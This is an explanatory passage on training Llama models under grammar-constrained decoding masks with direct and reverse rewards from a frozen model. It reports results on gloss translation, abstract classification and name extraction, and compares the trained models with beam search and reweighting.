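1. For each input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and beam search under the same mask supplies a fourth.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output in two ways. The direct reward measures how probable the output is given the input, and the reverse reward measures how well the model could reconstruct the input from the output.
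3. The program scales the two rewards to a similar spread and averages them.
4. Training raises the probability of outputs that beat the average of the other three and lowers the probability of the rest, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen model.

The frozen model scores the outputs without the mask. Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted tokens would hide how improbable a text was, since a token with a probability of 1% rises to 100% if it is the only one the mask permits.

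Tuccio and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama model on three tasks: translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), assigning scientific abstracts to fields, and extracting names from news text. The first task is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the others with versions of F1. All columns show results with the mask on.

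| Task | Model size | Frozen, greedy | Frozen, beam search | Trained, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Glosses | 3B | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.686 |
| Glosses | 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Abstracts | 3B | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Names | 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| Names | 3B | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
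| Names | 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

Training improved on greedy masking in all nine settings, by 9.8 points on average. It also beat beam search on glosses and abstracts, without the extra computation that beam search needs for every output. Beam search with the frozen model did better on names. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

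These gains are consistent with the derivation, in which attaching the rule afterwards is as good as training with it, because the derivation assumes exact conditioning and the same reward in both cases. Greedy masking is far from exact, so part of the gain may come from teaching the model to avoid beginnings that lead to poor endings. The rest comes from new information in the reward. On glosses, the direct reward alone, which uses only the model's existing preferences, raised the 1B model from 0.342 to 0.456, and adding the reverse reward raised it to 0.570. Training can change the relative probabilities of two permitted outputs, which exact conditioning never does. FactorDLM also used a second score to select among permitted samples, but had to compute it for every request.

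Correcting the frozen model's sampling helped less consistently. Tuccio and colleagues compared the trained 1B model with methods that draw ten samples and reweight them. On glosses, the method that corrects the bias of masking scored 0.302, below plain greedy masking at 0.339 and far below the trained model at 0.554. On abstracts, it scored 0.442, above the trained model's 0.400. This method also used the reverse reward, but at inference time, so a useful second score doesn't always have to be trained into the model.

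A model trained on the direct reward alone can drift towards generic outputs that contain little information about the input. With this training, the 1B model's score on abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288. Training on the reverse reward alone lowered the 8B model's score on names from 0.752 to 0.597. All these outputs obeyed the grammar. Stronger search during training could also lower scores. Widening the beam from 3 to 10 reduced the 1B model's score on glosses from 0.570 to 0.470.

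The mask has to stay on after training, since fine-tuning alone can't rule out forbidden texts. A new grammar requires a new training run, while a masking engine only has to compile it. Training under the constraint therefore makes the most sense when the grammar stays the same over many requests and greedy masking gives poor answers. If the schema changes with each request, a developer can instead use beam search or reweighting, which require extra computation.
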